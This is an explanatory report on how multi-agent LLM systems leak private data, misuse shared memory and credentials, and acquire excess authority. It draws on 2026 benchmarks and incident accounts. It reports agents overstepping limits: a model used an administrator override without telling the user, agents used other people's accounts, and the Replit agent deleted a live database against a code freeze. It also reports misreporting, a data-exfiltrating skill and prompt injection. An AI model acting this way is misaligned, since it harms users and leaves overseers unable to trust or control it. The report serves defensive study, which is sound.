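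Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Others, Acting for You*, measured this cost for 20 simulated users whose agents carried out tasks on websites. They compared agents that remembered only their own user's past tasks with agents that could also draw on lessons from other users. The benefit of sharing depended on what the agent already had:

| Share of tasks on websites the user's agent already knew | Gain in successful steps from sharing |
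|---|---|
| 0% | 4.10 percentage points |
| About 50% | 1.30 points |
| About 99% | −0.13 points |

Isolation therefore did harm only when an agent lacked relevant experience of its own. By that standard, the sales team's analyst has little need to see the mailer's work, but it does need to see how the gatherer's query ran.

Sharing also makes agents depend on the quality of one another's work. When Hu and colleagues replaced human demonstrations with recordings of agents' own attempts, success fell by 5.90 points when agents shared lessons and by 1.53 points when they didn't. This was partly because the shared lessons usually came from the same website as the task, so their quality mattered more.

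Filtering out weak attempts can also lower performance. In a test where agents began with empty memories, Hu and colleagues raised the share of correct steps required to store an attempt from half to nearly all. Agents that did not share memories then scored about 2.6 points lower, because they had fewer lessons to learn from.

Hu and colleagues' own design shares methods but not preferences. For example, agents can share the lesson that they should look up a user's rules for naming files, while the rules themselves stay in that user's private store. On the two benchmarks that involved preferences, this design's average scores were 0.2 to 7.6 points higher, across all four models, than those of a design that also pooled preferences.

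### Labels, records and checks

Labelling each item with its source and owner is not a reliable substitute for keeping users' memories apart. The labels let a model distinguish users' preferences, but it can still apply the wrong user's. In the pooled design, Hu and colleagues labelled every preference by source, identified the current user and told the agent not to apply anyone else's. When they examined the failures, they still found agents applying other users' preferences.

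Labels are more reliable when ordinary software enforces them. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* describes experiments with synthetic users in which an agent's memory search returned other people's entries. Any one of three measures blocked this: a separate store for each user, a search limited to entries with the right owner, or an ownership check after the search. The experiments concerned disclosure of private information, but the same measures would have kept user B's definition away from user C. They would not stop an agent from using its own user's outdated notes.

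A structured handoff, which passes named fields instead of free text, helps only if the fields include the limits on using the information. Yang and colleagues tested a database agent that stored each memory as a record with separate fields for the question, background knowledge and solution. Conventions still passed through easily because no field stated whom they applied to. Yang and colleagues suggest adding the user, task and scope to each record, but they did not test this. If a sales target were stored with its year, a program could reject it when the writer prepares a report for a different year.

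That check has to happen when the agent reads the record, because the target was correct when someone saved it. A check when the record is written can keep out false or hostile material before a summary hides it, but nobody can tell at that point who will use the record or when. Yang and colleagues checked records only when they were written, and point out that anything that gets past the check then spreads freely.

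Asking a model to check its own answer is unreliable while the contaminated text is still in its context. Wang found that this left contamination at 75% in GPT-4o mini and reduced it from 100% to 55% in Gemini 2.0 Flash. In Claude Sonnet 4, contamination rose from 70% to 80%, a difference of only two runs. A separate call with a clean context did better, reducing contamination in all eight models tested by 20% to 79%, with a median reduction of 36.5%. When a different model checked the answer against reference outputs, contamination was 10% or less in seven of the eight.

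## How private information passes between sub-agents

True and current information can also do harm in an agent system if it reaches the wrong recipient. In May, the sales team's report revealed that a large customer was close to insolvency. If the writer had left this out, the distributor would have learned nothing and a check of the report would have found no fault, but the clerk's confidential note would still have passed through several agents and files.

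### Leakage depends on the recipient

A value *v* leaks when it reaches any recipient outside *R*(*v*), the set of recipients allowed to have it. The same sentence about the customer therefore leaks when it reaches the mailer, but not when it reaches the finance director.

El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026), in *AgentLeak*, list seven channels through which a value can travel. In the sales team, the clerk's note could appear in all of them:

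| Channel | Example |
|---|---|
| Tool results | The database returns the notes column to the gatherer |
| Messages between agents | The gatherer sends the whole table to the writer |
| Tool arguments | The writer sends the table to an outside charting service |
| Shared memory | The gatherer saves the table where the mailer can read it |
| Logs | The trace records every step for whoever maintains the system |
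| Files | The writer stores a spreadsheet next to the report |
| Final output | The report mentions the customer |

Checking the report alone covers only the last row of the table. El Yagoubi and colleagues describe finding this problem in real healthcare workflows, where a scheduling agent returned a clean appointment confirmation but had sent the patient's complete medical record to another agent.

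Some of these leaks are more serious than others. El Yagoubi and colleagues distinguish between sharing more than the task needs and a breach, in which an unauthorised person or company receives the data. Sharing too much breaks a rule even if nobody outside sees the data. It also makes a breach more likely, because a log or a compromised agent can later expose what was shared inside the system.

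### Leakage inside the system and in the final answer

AgentLeak is a benchmark of 1,000 office tasks in healthcare, finance, law and corporate administration. Each task typically comes with 29 private fields, of which the agent needs about three. For instance, to book a follow-up appointment, the agent needs the patient's name and preferences but not the diagnosis.

Five models did each task twice, once as a single agent and once as a coordinator with one worker. Pattern matching and a small model judge checked for private fields the task did not require. In the 4,979 usable pairs of runs, the single agent leaked private data in its final answer 43.2% of the time, compared with 27.2% for the two agents. But the two agents leaked private data in their messages to each other in 68.8% of runs, and in shared memory in 46.7%.

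El Yagoubi and colleagues conclude that checking only the final output misses 41.7% of violations. That figure is actually the share of all runs in which the final answer was clean but something leaked inside. Among runs with any leak, the share with a clean final answer was about 60%. It varied widely between models:

| Model | Leak in final answer | Leak in messages | Leaking runs with a clean final answer |
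|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.3% | 28.1% | 88% |
| GPT-4o | 17.2% | 76.8% | 78% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.9% | 67.8% | 61% |
| GPT-4o mini | 41.2% | 75.3% | 45% |
| Mistral Large | 47.5% | 96.2% | 51% |

The last column is calculated from the paper's figures. Checking only the final answers would have missed most of the leaks from the two models with the cleanest answers, so a clean answer is weak evidence that nothing leaked. Checking the messages would have caught nearly every leaking run, because every run that leaked in shared memory also leaked in a message or the final answer.

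Agents also leaked private data through outside tools and logs. In a sample of 100 tasks per model, they passed unneeded private data to outside tools in 62 to 86% of cases. Private data generally appeared in the logs even more often, because the logs recorded the model's reasoning. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, sent private data to a tool in 74% of cases and wrote it to the logs in 85%.

Attacks made almost no difference to these rates. Messages leaked in 69.3% of runs without an attack and in 66.3% of runs with a strong one. El Yagoubi and colleagues elsewhere report much lower rates, 28 to 35%, for messages in four common frameworks without attacks. They attribute the gap to the attacks in the main test, but attacks can't explain it because the 69.3% was also measured without them. The choice of tasks or the measurement method probably accounts for the gap, so the exact rates may not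 carry over to other systems.

The standard is also strict, because a message counts as a leak if it contains a single unneeded field, even when both agents belong to the same company and nobody else sees it. All five models date from 2024, and newer ones may share less.

### How the shape of the team changes who learns a value

In *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026) tested what happens when a team of agents grows but the rules about who may know what stay the same. They ran 485 multi-agent AgentLeak scenarios in six arrangements each. The original two agents kept their permissions, and the added agents had none. The table shows how often a protected value reached an added agent when nobody was attacking the system.

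| Arrangement | Value reached an added agent |
|---|---|
| Coordinator and one worker | 0% |
| Coordinator and six workers | 35.3% |
| Four agents that all message one another | 45.6% |
| Seven agents that all message one another | 44.1% |
| Ten agents that all message one another | 44.7% |
| Seven agents in a two-level hierarchy | 49.9% |

The smallest team's value is zero by definition because it has no added agents. In the other rows, the arrangement of the agents mattered more than their number. Growing a fully connected team from four to ten agents made no clear difference. The share of scenarios with a leak in any channel stayed between 60.6% and 62.8% throughout, so a monitor that only counted leaks would have missed the change in who received them.

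These results came from one model, Qwen3-32B, in the LangGraph framework. Three other models also disclosed values to added agents, but at very different rates, such as 57 to 66% for GPT-5 mini and 9 to 12% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Gemini rarely forwarded structured data such as phone numbers and salaries, but in the hierarchy it passed on internal notes in 36.4% of cases and criminal histories in 63.6%. The clerk's remark about the customer is an internal note, a kind of data that even Gemini, which disclosed the least, often shared.

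The software connecting the agents also affected how far a value travelled. Ogundoyin and Ikram compared LangGraph with AutoGen in the hierarchy, using the same model. AutoGen exposed the value in 34.0% of runs when an added agent was one step from the agent that first held it, but in 2.8% when every added agent was at least two steps away. In LangGraph, the rates were 55.9% and 60.3%.

A likely reason is that an AutoGen agent has to repeat the value in a new message to pass it on, whereas LangGraph keeps a shared state that later agents can read. So narrow handoffs seem to limit leakage, as they do other unwanted material. But when Ogundoyin and Ikram compared eight frameworks, AutoGen had by far the highest overall leakage. It leaked the value in 43.4% of the recorded events they assessed, compared with less than 1% in Google's ADK, OpenAI's Agents SDK and two others. The paper does not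 establish what caused this gap, so a company would have to test its own system.

Asking another agent to confirm a fact was a common way to disclose it. In their longer runs, Ogundoyin and Ikram scripted the type of each turn. A specific value was disclosed in 25.9% of the turns in which one agent asked another to confirm it, compared with at most 2.7% of turns of any other type. Cross-checking can therefore expose private data even when it stops errors from spreading. The sales team could avoid this by having the analyst check totals against the database instead of asking the gatherer about individual customers.

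Ogundoyin and Ikram also checked whether agents could work out a hidden value from clues in one channel or several combined. They found no instance of this in about 179,000 cases. In these tasks at least, values leaked because an agent stated them and others passed them on.

### Removing values for each recipient

Removing private values from every message is safe but crude, because some agents need them. Ogundoyin and Ikram built a filter called RECONS that takes the recipient into account:

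1. Pattern matching and language models look for protected values in a message.
2. A program checks whether the recipient is allowed to have each value it finds.
3. Allowed values pass unchanged. The filter replaces a forbidden name with a pseudonym, encrypts an account number into another string in the same format, and rewrites or deletes sensitive prose.

They compared it with three simpler methods on 405 scenarios not used in development. Presidio, an open-source privacy tool, deletes predefined types of personal data. Blanket redaction deletes every protected value it finds. A fixed list passes the same fields to every recipient.

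| Method | Forbidden disclosures that remained | Permitted disclosures that survived |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 35.5% | 34.7% |
| Blanket redaction | 28.3% | 20.5% |
| Fixed list of permitted fields | 29.8% | 100% |
| RECONS | 29.3% | 94.1% |

RECONS let through about as many forbidden disclosures as blanket redaction and kept far more of the permitted ones. The fixed list of permitted fields blocked almost as many forbidden disclosures as RECONS and kept even more permitted ones, so most of the advantage over blanket redaction came from having any such list. Knowing the recipient helped in a narrower set of cases. On the development scenarios, the fixed list let 50 of 2,092 forbidden values reach added agents, and the recipient rule stopped all 50.

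The figures for permitted disclosures are not very reliable, because they come from 303 disclosures in only 10 scenarios. The paper also reports that none of these disclosures remained when the system removed nothing, although an unchanged message should still contain all of them.

Of the remaining leaks, 95.5% happened because the filter never recognised the value. It missed sensitive prose most often, letting through 55.7% of forbidden disclosures of that kind. Rewording is a large part of the difficulty. Of 226 leaks that El Yagoubi and colleagues sorted by type, 184 were paraphrases, such as saying that a patient is being treated for diabetes instead of giving the diagnosis code. Even deliberate rewording can reveal too much. RECONS changed "pending harassment lawsuit" to "pending legal matter", but its own judge still counted this as a leak.

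El Yagoubi and colleagues measured how a simpler filter affects task success, which Ogundoyin and Ikram did not do for theirs. The simpler filter masked private fields in messages and memory unless the task required them there. In 120 scenarios, internal leakage fell from 31.5% to 2.4%, and the share of completed tasks fell from 78.6% to 73.9%. In most of the lost tasks, agents had a legitimate need to share private data. When El Yagoubi and colleagues blocked all sharing of sensitive data in 50 other scenarios, agents completed only 35 to 65% of tasks.

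### One agent serving several people

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, describe how even a single agent can include one person's data in its answer to another when it handles requests from several people in the same context. Most models learn from conversations with a single user, so they have no reliable way to track whose information is whose.

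As evidence, Reid and colleagues cite a leakage rate of about 40% when models summarised meetings with several participants, despite explicit instructions to protect private information. The figure comes from *Can LLMs Keep a Secret?* by Mireshghallah, Kim and colleagues, which first appeared in October 2023, so the models tested are about three years old. It also measures what a model discloses in one piece of writing, not what happens as agents pass information on. Prompt instructions did not reliably keep secrets then, but the 40% is not an estimate for current systems.

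Leaks may become more likely as a conversation gets longer. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Reid et al., 2026) reports that models became considerably less able to withhold information as an interaction went on. A test with only one exchange would then overstate an agent's safety.

An agent answering a group must include only what the participant with the fewest permissions may see. If three managers may see a clerk's note but a distributor may not, an agent writing to all four must leave it out. According to *PrivacyFlow* (2026), the MuPPET benchmark applies this rule to 562 simulated workplace chats in which an assistant speaks for one user in front of others and remembers its private conversations with that user.

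When users share an agent's memory, private information can leak between them even if they never share a conversation. For example, one employee tells the agent about a planned dismissal, the agent saves a note, and a later search returns that note to a colleague. *PiSAs* (2026), a benchmark in which several users share one agent system, therefore labels each piece of information with the users who may see it. It checks for leaks in messages and shared memory as well as in answers.

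Limiting a memory search by owner is simple when each note belongs to one user, but a summary of several users' notes needs a rule about who may read it. Deletion also matters because, as *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* points out, a store without expiry dates keeps accumulating sensitive material, which a later search could expose.

### When sharing too little is a failure

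An agent could avoid every leak by telling other agents nothing, but it would then be useless to them. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* examines both sharing too much and sharing too little in more than 2,500 runs with 2026 models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. The agents acted for different people or companies, and each had private files and instructions.

Agents often overshared out of habit. They pasted whole files into messages when the recipient needed only one fact. One agent sent private contact keys along with a record of what customers had consented to. Buyers' agents routinely revealed their private spending rules to sellers.

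Checks of a negotiation's outcome can miss a leak. In one case, agents for a supplier and a client negotiated compensation for a service failure. Both filed the same settlement of 24,000 dollars, which passed all ten checks of the outcome. But the supplier's agent had argued its case by disclosing the cause of the failure, which it had been instructed to keep confidential. It scored 4 out of 10 in a separate assessment of its conduct.

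Sharing too little also caused failures. An agent preparing an antitrust case reported that an expert's report had not been provided, but it had never contacted the agent that had the report. In a security scenario, an agent had private orders to conceal which computer an attacker had used. Another agent sent it proof of the true source, but it still named a decoy in its official record.

Whether an agent should withhold information depends on its role. A buyer's agent should hide the highest price its client will pay, but a compliance agent should not hide evidence of an attack. A filter that only counts disclosed secrets would flag neither omission. An evaluator has to know what each agent owes to the party it represents and to the others involved. The study shows that recent models still make both errors, but it does not report how often.

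### Prompts and labels

The easiest defence is to tell agents to keep private information private. El Yagoubi and colleagues tested this on tasks that involved no attack and were chosen to be difficult for defences. The instruction reduced leaks in the final answer from 48% to 19%, but reduced leaks inside the system only from 31% to 29%. A filter on the final answer reduced leaks there to 1% and had no effect on internal leaks. Models seem to apply the instruction mainly to what they tell the user.

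Models can also leak information that they recognize as private. Ogundoyin and Ikram cite earlier work on a tool called PrivacyChecker, in which models correctly identified sensitive content 98% of the time but still leaked it in about a third of interactions.

Labels offer a stronger guarantee because ordinary code enforces them. Each value carries a list of the recipients who may have it, and a program checks that list before the value leaves for another agent, a tool or a reader. When a program combines two values *a* and *b*, the result may go only to those allowed to have both:

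*R*(result) = *R*(*a*) ∩ *R*(*b*)

Suppose the managers and the distributor may see the regional totals, but only the managers and the finance director may see the clerk's notes. A text that draws on both may then go only to the managers. The mail program would block any attempt to send it to the distributor, whatever the writer decided and however it worded the passage. This also avoids the main weakness of filters like RECONS, since the program doesn't have to detect the secret in the text.

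FIDES, a 2025 system, tracks such labels while agents run. Ogundoyin and Ikram report that it blocked every policy violation in AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injection attacks, and let agents complete more tasks than cruder tracking did. Those tests involved attackers, so they do not show how many ordinary tasks labels would block in a system whose agents overshare by accident.

Labels become too restrictive when the program cannot determine which inputs affected an output. A model's answer might depend on anything in its context. If the writer has read one confidential note, the program has to assume, to be safe, that any part of its report may reveal that note, even a paragraph about an unrelated region. The label then blocks the entire report from the distributor. In a long task, more and more material can end up with a label that almost nobody satisfies.

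Ogundoyin and Ikram added a look-ahead rule that blocked a value if an authorised recipient had any possible route for passing it to an unauthorised agent, whether or not an agent would use that route. The rule stopped 14 of 17 permitted disclosures. They left it out of the final system and suggest acting instead on evidence that an agent is forwarding the value.

Reid and colleagues recommend two designs that reduce the problem by keeping private values out of the model's context. In one, agents work with placeholders, such as CUSTOMER_17 in place of a name, and a trusted program fills in the real value only if the reader is allowed to have it. In the other, a model writes a script to process the data without having access to the data itself. A special interpreter runs the script, tracks which inputs each value came from and blocks the value from going to a forbidden destination. This tracking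 means the interpreter doesn't have to treat the whole report as confidential.

Both designs work best when the agent does not need to understand the private material. An agent can address an email using a placeholder, but it cannot explain a fall in sales from a note it can't read. Someone also has to assign the labels correctly. If clerks use the notes column for both delivery times and confidential remarks, a single label for the column will either block harmless notes or release private ones.

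Even a correct label covers only the value itself. Reid and colleagues point out that agents can disclose a private commitment in how they justify a decision, and that another party can draw conclusions from a pattern of refusals and concessions. If the sales team's agent discusses every customer except one, the distributor may guess why.

For the May report, the company could have avoided most of this by giving the gatherer a query that returned totals without the notes column. The note then could not have reached the other agents' messages, the shared folder or the logs. The writer would have had to report the regional dip without explaining it, or ask a manager for an explanation that the distributor was allowed to read.

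## How agents come to hold more authority than their task needs

A narrower login would have prevented the deletion of old orders in June. The database log shows a valid login, a command within that login's permissions and a successful result. An engineer reading it would find nothing wrong, because the database checks what the login allows and has no record of what the company asked the gatherer to do.

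*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between whether an agent holds a valid credential and whether the person who set the task gave it authority for a particular action. Such a log does not make this distinction. In June, the agent held a valid credential but had not been given authority for the action, and the database checked only the credential.

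### Least privilege and the confused deputy

The rule of least privilege comes from Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Its main purpose is to limit the damage from an accident or error. It also leaves fewer programs to examine when somebody misuses a privilege.

Saltzer and Schroeder also explained why excess access tends to stay hidden. In normal use, people rarely try to do things they should not be able to do, so access granted by mistake causes no trouble, whereas a mistaken refusal stops something from working and is soon noticed. They therefore recommended refusing access unless a rule grants it. Excess access is more dangerous with agents, because an agent looking for a way to finish its task may try a command that no employee would have thought of.

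Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), describes what can happen when a program holds authority from two sources. The case comes from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers:

1. The company let its compiler, a program that translates source code, write files in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics there.
2. The company's billing records were in the same directory.
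3. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the billing file.
4. The operating system saw that the compiler had permission to write in that directory and let it overwrite the billing records.

The user did not have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did. The compiler had no way to specify to the operating system that the user's authority applied to the debugging output and its own only to the statistics. Hardy points out that the code was correct when it was written and became wrong when the company widened the compiler's permissions.

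Hardy's remedy is a capability, an unforgeable token that identifies a file and grants the right to use it. The user would have had to give the compiler a token for the billing file, but did not have one.

An agent is often in the compiler's position. If the distributor asks the mailer for a document in the sales team's shared folder, the system checks only whether the mailer may read it, not whether the distributor may.

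### Where the excess comes from

A harness often gives an agent all its tools at the start, before anyone knows which ones the request will need. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026 in public repositories for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting tools to agents. A growing share of these tools take actions rather than only fetch information. The servers that provide such tools also often run with broad access to their host machine.

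A token, the string a program presents in place of a password, can allow more than its name suggests. The name "monthly report" describes a token's purpose, but the service checks only the token's permissions. If the service issues only tokens with full access to an account, a program using the reporting token can also delete the account's data.

An agent can also pick up credentials that nobody meant to give it. Developers often keep passwords and keys in configuration files beside their code. An agent that can read those files and use the network effectively has all the access those credentials grant, even though none of them appear in its list of tools.

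Sub-agents add to the problem when they inherit all of the main agent's authority. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) tested a set-up modelled on common practice, in which the main agent passes one broad credential unchanged to its sub-agents and tools, and the agent's own reasoning determines what is allowed. A hijacked agent succeeded in all four attacks, which included misusing its authority as a confused deputy and giving a sub-agent too much access. The paper also checked four frameworks and protocols for eight identity and delegation safeguards. By default, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen provided none of them, and MCP provided some. The findings for CrewAI and AutoGen come from inspecting their code, not from attacks.

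A natural rule is that a sub-agent's authority must be a subset of its parent's. In an example from *DelegateGuard* (2026), an orchestrator that is allowed to read, transform, send and delegate work on confidential contracts creates a formatting agent that is allowed only to transform them and send them to the user. The rule stops authority from growing as agents delegate, but someone still has to work out what authority the formatting agent needs. Under DelegateGuard's conditions, a parent could pass on every operation and destination it has, as long as the sub-agent has less room to delegate further.

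### Authority as sets

The gatherer's position in June can be written as sets of permissions. Let *G* be what the company granted and *N* what the step needed:

*G* = {read orders, read notes, change orders, delete orders, write to shared folder}

*N* = {read orders, write to shared folder}

The excess is what remains after removing *N* from *G*:

*G* \ *N* = {read notes, change orders, delete orders}

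The deletion in June used one of these excess permissions. Which permissions are excess depends on the step. If the company asked the gatherer to correct a wrong order one month, "change orders" would belong in *N* that month.

Now add the mailer, with permissions *M*:

*M* = {read shared folder, email outsiders}

Sending the clerk's notes to an outsider takes two permissions, *P* = {read notes, email outsiders}. The gatherer has only the first and the mailer only the second, but together they have both:

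*P* ⊄ *G*, *P* ⊄ *M*, *P* ⊆ *G* ∪ *M*

They also need a way to pass the notes along, and the shared folder provides one.

Taking "read notes" away from the gatherer would prevent this leak. But suppose the managers want the notes summarised in an internal report, and the mailer must write to distributors. Each agent then has only the permissions its task needs, but together they can still leak the notes. For this reason, *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) argues that companies should review what connected agents can do together as well as what each may do alone. Such a review would also cover an agent that cannot read sensitive data but can approve another agent's request to read it.

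Parisel's method draws an arrow from one agent to another if their combined permissions reach far enough across the company and either the first can write something the second reads or the two can message each other. It then counts the permissions of every agent reachable along the arrows. The method is deliberately cautious because it includes routes that agents may never use. If most agents in a company can message one another, it could flag nearly everything unless the threshold for drawing an arrow is high.

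*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) defines "semantic privilege escalation" as a sequence of authorised calls whose combined effect goes beyond what anyone intended to authorise. Checks on single calls cannot detect such sequences, but reviewing the combined result can work better. In controlled experiments in *Deny Without Disabling* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), agents made contributions that were acceptable separately but together enabled a prohibited use. Reviewing the combined product reduced the share of prohibited uses that went through from 86.0% to zero, without blocking authorised work. Surapani and colleagues still list limits on accumulated access among the main unsolved problems.

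### Choosing a stronger tool than necessary

Excess authority does harm only when an agent uses it. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents use it unnecessarily in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*. They wrote 544 scenarios in areas such as databases, healthcare and cloud infrastructure. Each had six simulated tools, three with modest permissions and three with broader ones, and any of the six could complete the task alone. Two models and then human reviewers checked this, so an agent could not justify choosing a broader tool by saying that the others were inadequate.

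Each weaker tool failed on its first call with a temporary error, such as a lost connection, and worked if the agent called it again. The stronger tools always worked. Yang and colleagues counted a case as over-privileged if the agent used a stronger tool within five turns, before trying every weaker option.

Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B and 55.9% for Llama 3.1 8B, both small open models. It was below 10% for GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Claude's rate was about 3% in the paper's breakdown by type of risk. Models most often took administrator rights or bypassed a safety check. They were least likely to choose a tool that affected more users or systems than the task required.

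Some agents used the stronger tool immediately. When a user asked Qwen3-4B to raise a limit in a test environment, it first called an administrator's override that skipped the usual validation. It then told the user it had updated the limit, without mentioning the override.

More often, the better models changed tools after an error. GPT-5.2 used a stronger tool unnecessarily in 53 scenarios. The stronger tool was its first choice in only 5 of these; it had already tried one weaker tool in 13 and two in 35. The order of the calls suggests that errors prompted most of these switches, although the experiment had no comparison group in which the weaker tools worked on the first call. The test also put agents that moved from one weak tool to the next at a disadvantage, because each new tool failed on its first call, whereas repeating a call would have succeeded.

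Agents that retried failing calls were found to be less likely to invent an answer. Persistence helps when the agent repeats the same call or tries another tool with limited permissions. But if it switches to an administrator's tool, the task succeeds and the original error goes unnoticed.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests did not reliably help. Yang and colleagues applied a safety training method called AgentAlign to two small models:

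| Model | Harmfulness score, before and after | Unnecessary use of stronger tools, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 67.4% → 10.5% | 68.8% → 62.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41.9% → 6.7% | 50.4% → 60.7% |

Requests to raise a limit or enroll a student are harmless, so a model trained to detect harmful requests has no grounds to flag them.

Telling models to prefer the weakest sufficient tool and to retry before escalating reduced the problem, but less so once tools began to fail. Training aimed at the problem worked better. Yang and colleagues first showed worked examples to the models, then rewarded them for finishing with weaker tools and penalised them for using a stronger one too early. Qwen3-8B's rate fell from 64.9% to 27.0%, with little change in its scores on general tests. The training and test scenarios differed, but in both a tool failed once and then worked, so the model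 may have partly learned to call a tool twice, which would help less in a real outage. Even after training, its rate was nearly three times that of GPT-5.2, which had received no such training.

### Skills that do more than the user asked

Users can extend an agent by installing a skill, a package of written instructions that often includes scripts. *SkillScope* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill called "deep-work" that records periods of concentrated work and charts them. When a user asks for last week's chart, the agent provides it, but the skill also tells the agent to send the report, network settings and traces of the user's command history to an outside Telegram account.

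Other skills are excessive only for some requests. A skill for analysing code can collect details of the user's machine and upload a report. That is appropriate if the user asked for both. If the user wanted only a local summary of recent changes, the same steps expose files that may contain secret keys. Wu and colleagues therefore judge each sensitive action against the user's request, and count it as over-privileged if the request does not authorise it or if the agent can complete the task without it. To test the second condition, SkillScope reruns the task without the action.

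Wu and colleagues collected 68,312 usable skills from public marketplaces and found over-privileged actions in 6,590, or 9.6%. About 55% of these skills mainly ran unnecessary commands or other operations, and the rest collected or sent too much data. Written instructions caused at least some of the excess in 5,541 of them, and scripts did in 1,498, so scanning only the code would miss most cases.

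False alarms could inflate SkillScope's count of 6,590 flagged skills. On a hand-labelled set, it wrongly flagged 6 of 100 clean skills. At that rate, more than half of the 6,590 would be false alarms. But when Wu and colleagues checked a sample of 300 flagged skills by hand, they estimated that 94% of the flags were correct. The clean skills in the labelled set were probably harder to judge than most.

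Two skills that are harmless on their own can also be dangerous together. *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (2026) tested cases in which one skill finds a target and another acts on it. Reviewing every combination quickly becomes impractical, since just 20 skills form 380 ordered pairs and 6,840 ordered triples.

### Using another person's account

An agent that serves several people can become a confused deputy through its memory. If it saves Alice's password while working for her and later finds it while working for Bob, it may carry out Bob's task in Alice's account, and the airline or shop will accept the login as valid.

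In *Whose Credential Is It?*, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied how shared memory can expose other users' credentials to an agent. They used AppWorld, a simulated set of apps with 99 users, put 763 past logins into a shared memory, and had the agent retrieve five notes for each task. For 84.7% of the apps a task required, those notes included another user's credential. Agents seldom used these credentials. DeepSeek Flash used another person's account in none of 60 runs when the notes described earlier sessions, and in 3 of 60 when they presented the logins as facts about the current user.

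Each of the seven models used the wrong account in 28 to 33 of 35 runs when So and colleagues replaced the user's own credential for one app with somebody else's and labelled the credential list as coming from "my previous sessions". The models changed something in that account in 4 to 15 of the runs. A model that did so was arguably following its memory, and the only sign of the error was a username that did not match the user. So and colleagues designed the test to provoke this error, so the rates do not estimate how common it is.

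Success checks missed some of these errors. In 29 runs, the agent passed AppWorld's official test while using another person's account. In one of them, DeepSeek used somebody else's saved card to buy the earbuds its user had asked for, and passed all nine checks.

The table shows how the contents of memory affected the number of runs, out of 35, in which the agent used the wrong account:

| What the agent had | DeepSeek Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.4 |
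|---|---|---|---|
| List of logins with no owners | 31 | 31 | 28 |
| The same list, plus an instruction to use only the user's own | 13 | 25 | 18 |
| The same list, with the owner's name after each login | 23 | 28 | 15 |
| Notes on earlier sessions with no owners | 9 | 20 | 12 |
| The same notes, each beginning with the owner's name | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Across all the paired runs, naming the owner in the note reduced misuse from 92 to 1 of 305. Keeping the user's own credential in memory also nearly eliminated it. But when the notes wrongly named the current user as the owner, DeepSeek used the other person's account in 13 of 35 runs and Claude in 19. To prevent such errors, So and colleagues recommend taking the owner's name from the authenticated session. They also recommend treating the label as a second layer behind separate stores for each user, because only separate stores removed the exposure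 itself.

### How prompt injection exploits excess authority

Prompt injection lets an outsider use whatever authority an agent holds. Surapani and colleagues treat it as a form of the confused deputy, in which text from a web page or email causes the agent to misuse the user's authority. The writer of the text needs no password because the agent already has one, and the service again receives a call it permits. An injected instruction to delete orders would fail if the gatherer could only read them. Training agents to ignore all instructions in what they read would also stop useful work. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that tool documentation is meant to change what an agent does, so malicious instructions have to be distinguished by where they came from and how far they change the task. Least privilege limits the damage without requiring that distinction, but it cannot prevent an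 attack that uses only permissions the task needs.

### The case for broad access

The simplest argument for broad access is that agents with too little cannot finish their work. When Wu and colleagues deleted every action that SkillScope had found excessive for some request, agents could complete only 144 of 249 legitimate tasks. An action that is excessive for one request is often essential for another. When they instead made each action depend on the user's request, agents completed all 249 tasks, and excessive uses still fell from 472 to 54.

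It is also hard to know in advance which permissions a task will need. An agent summarising one GitLab issue may find that the issue depends on a second one and decide to read that too. A policy written from the user's request would block this sensible step. If the user then asks for something new, the system has to revise the policy while the agent's context contains text written by strangers. Christodorescu and colleagues note that clearing the context first would be safe, but the agent would lose what it had learned.

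Hardy met the same difficulty with ordinary software. Every time Tymshare's engineers changed the rules for opening files, they either made some secure program insecure by widening them or broke a legitimate one by narrowing them. The rules eventually contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

These arguments support flexible permissions more than permanently broad ones. They also support read access more than delete access, because an agent can rarely predict everything it will need to read but seldom needs to delete data to produce a report. With a read-only login, the gatherer would have been stuck with a slow query in June, which might have delayed the report and led someone to ask why.

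## Cases in which agents did damage with working permissions

In 2025 and 2026, coding agents deleted the live databases of three small companies, and the people involved published detailed accounts. In each case, the agent had enough access to delete the data, and the software carried out the agent's command. None of the three tasks required the agent to delete anything from the live system.

### Replit and SaaStr, July 2025

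Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an app on Replit. Replit users describe a program in ordinary language, and an agent writes and runs it. Lemkin's app was a front end for a database of business contacts, according to a Fast Company article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*.

SaaStr explains in its own account that the agent could change the live contacts because Replit then used one database for both development and live data. Lemkin had assumed the two were separate. He had also declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software, and warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. But the freeze existed only as text in the agent's instructions, and SaaStr found that Replit offered no way to enforce it.

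On the ninth day, the agent wiped the records of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies. Hackaday's *Vibe Coding Goes Wrong As AI Wipes Entire Database* quotes the message Lemkin saw, in which the agent wrote that the system had worked when he last logged in but that the database now "appears empty", suggesting that something had cleared the data in between. The message did not mention that the agent had run the command that cleared it. SaaStr calls this an attempt to conceal the deletion, but the command may no longer have been in the agent's context.

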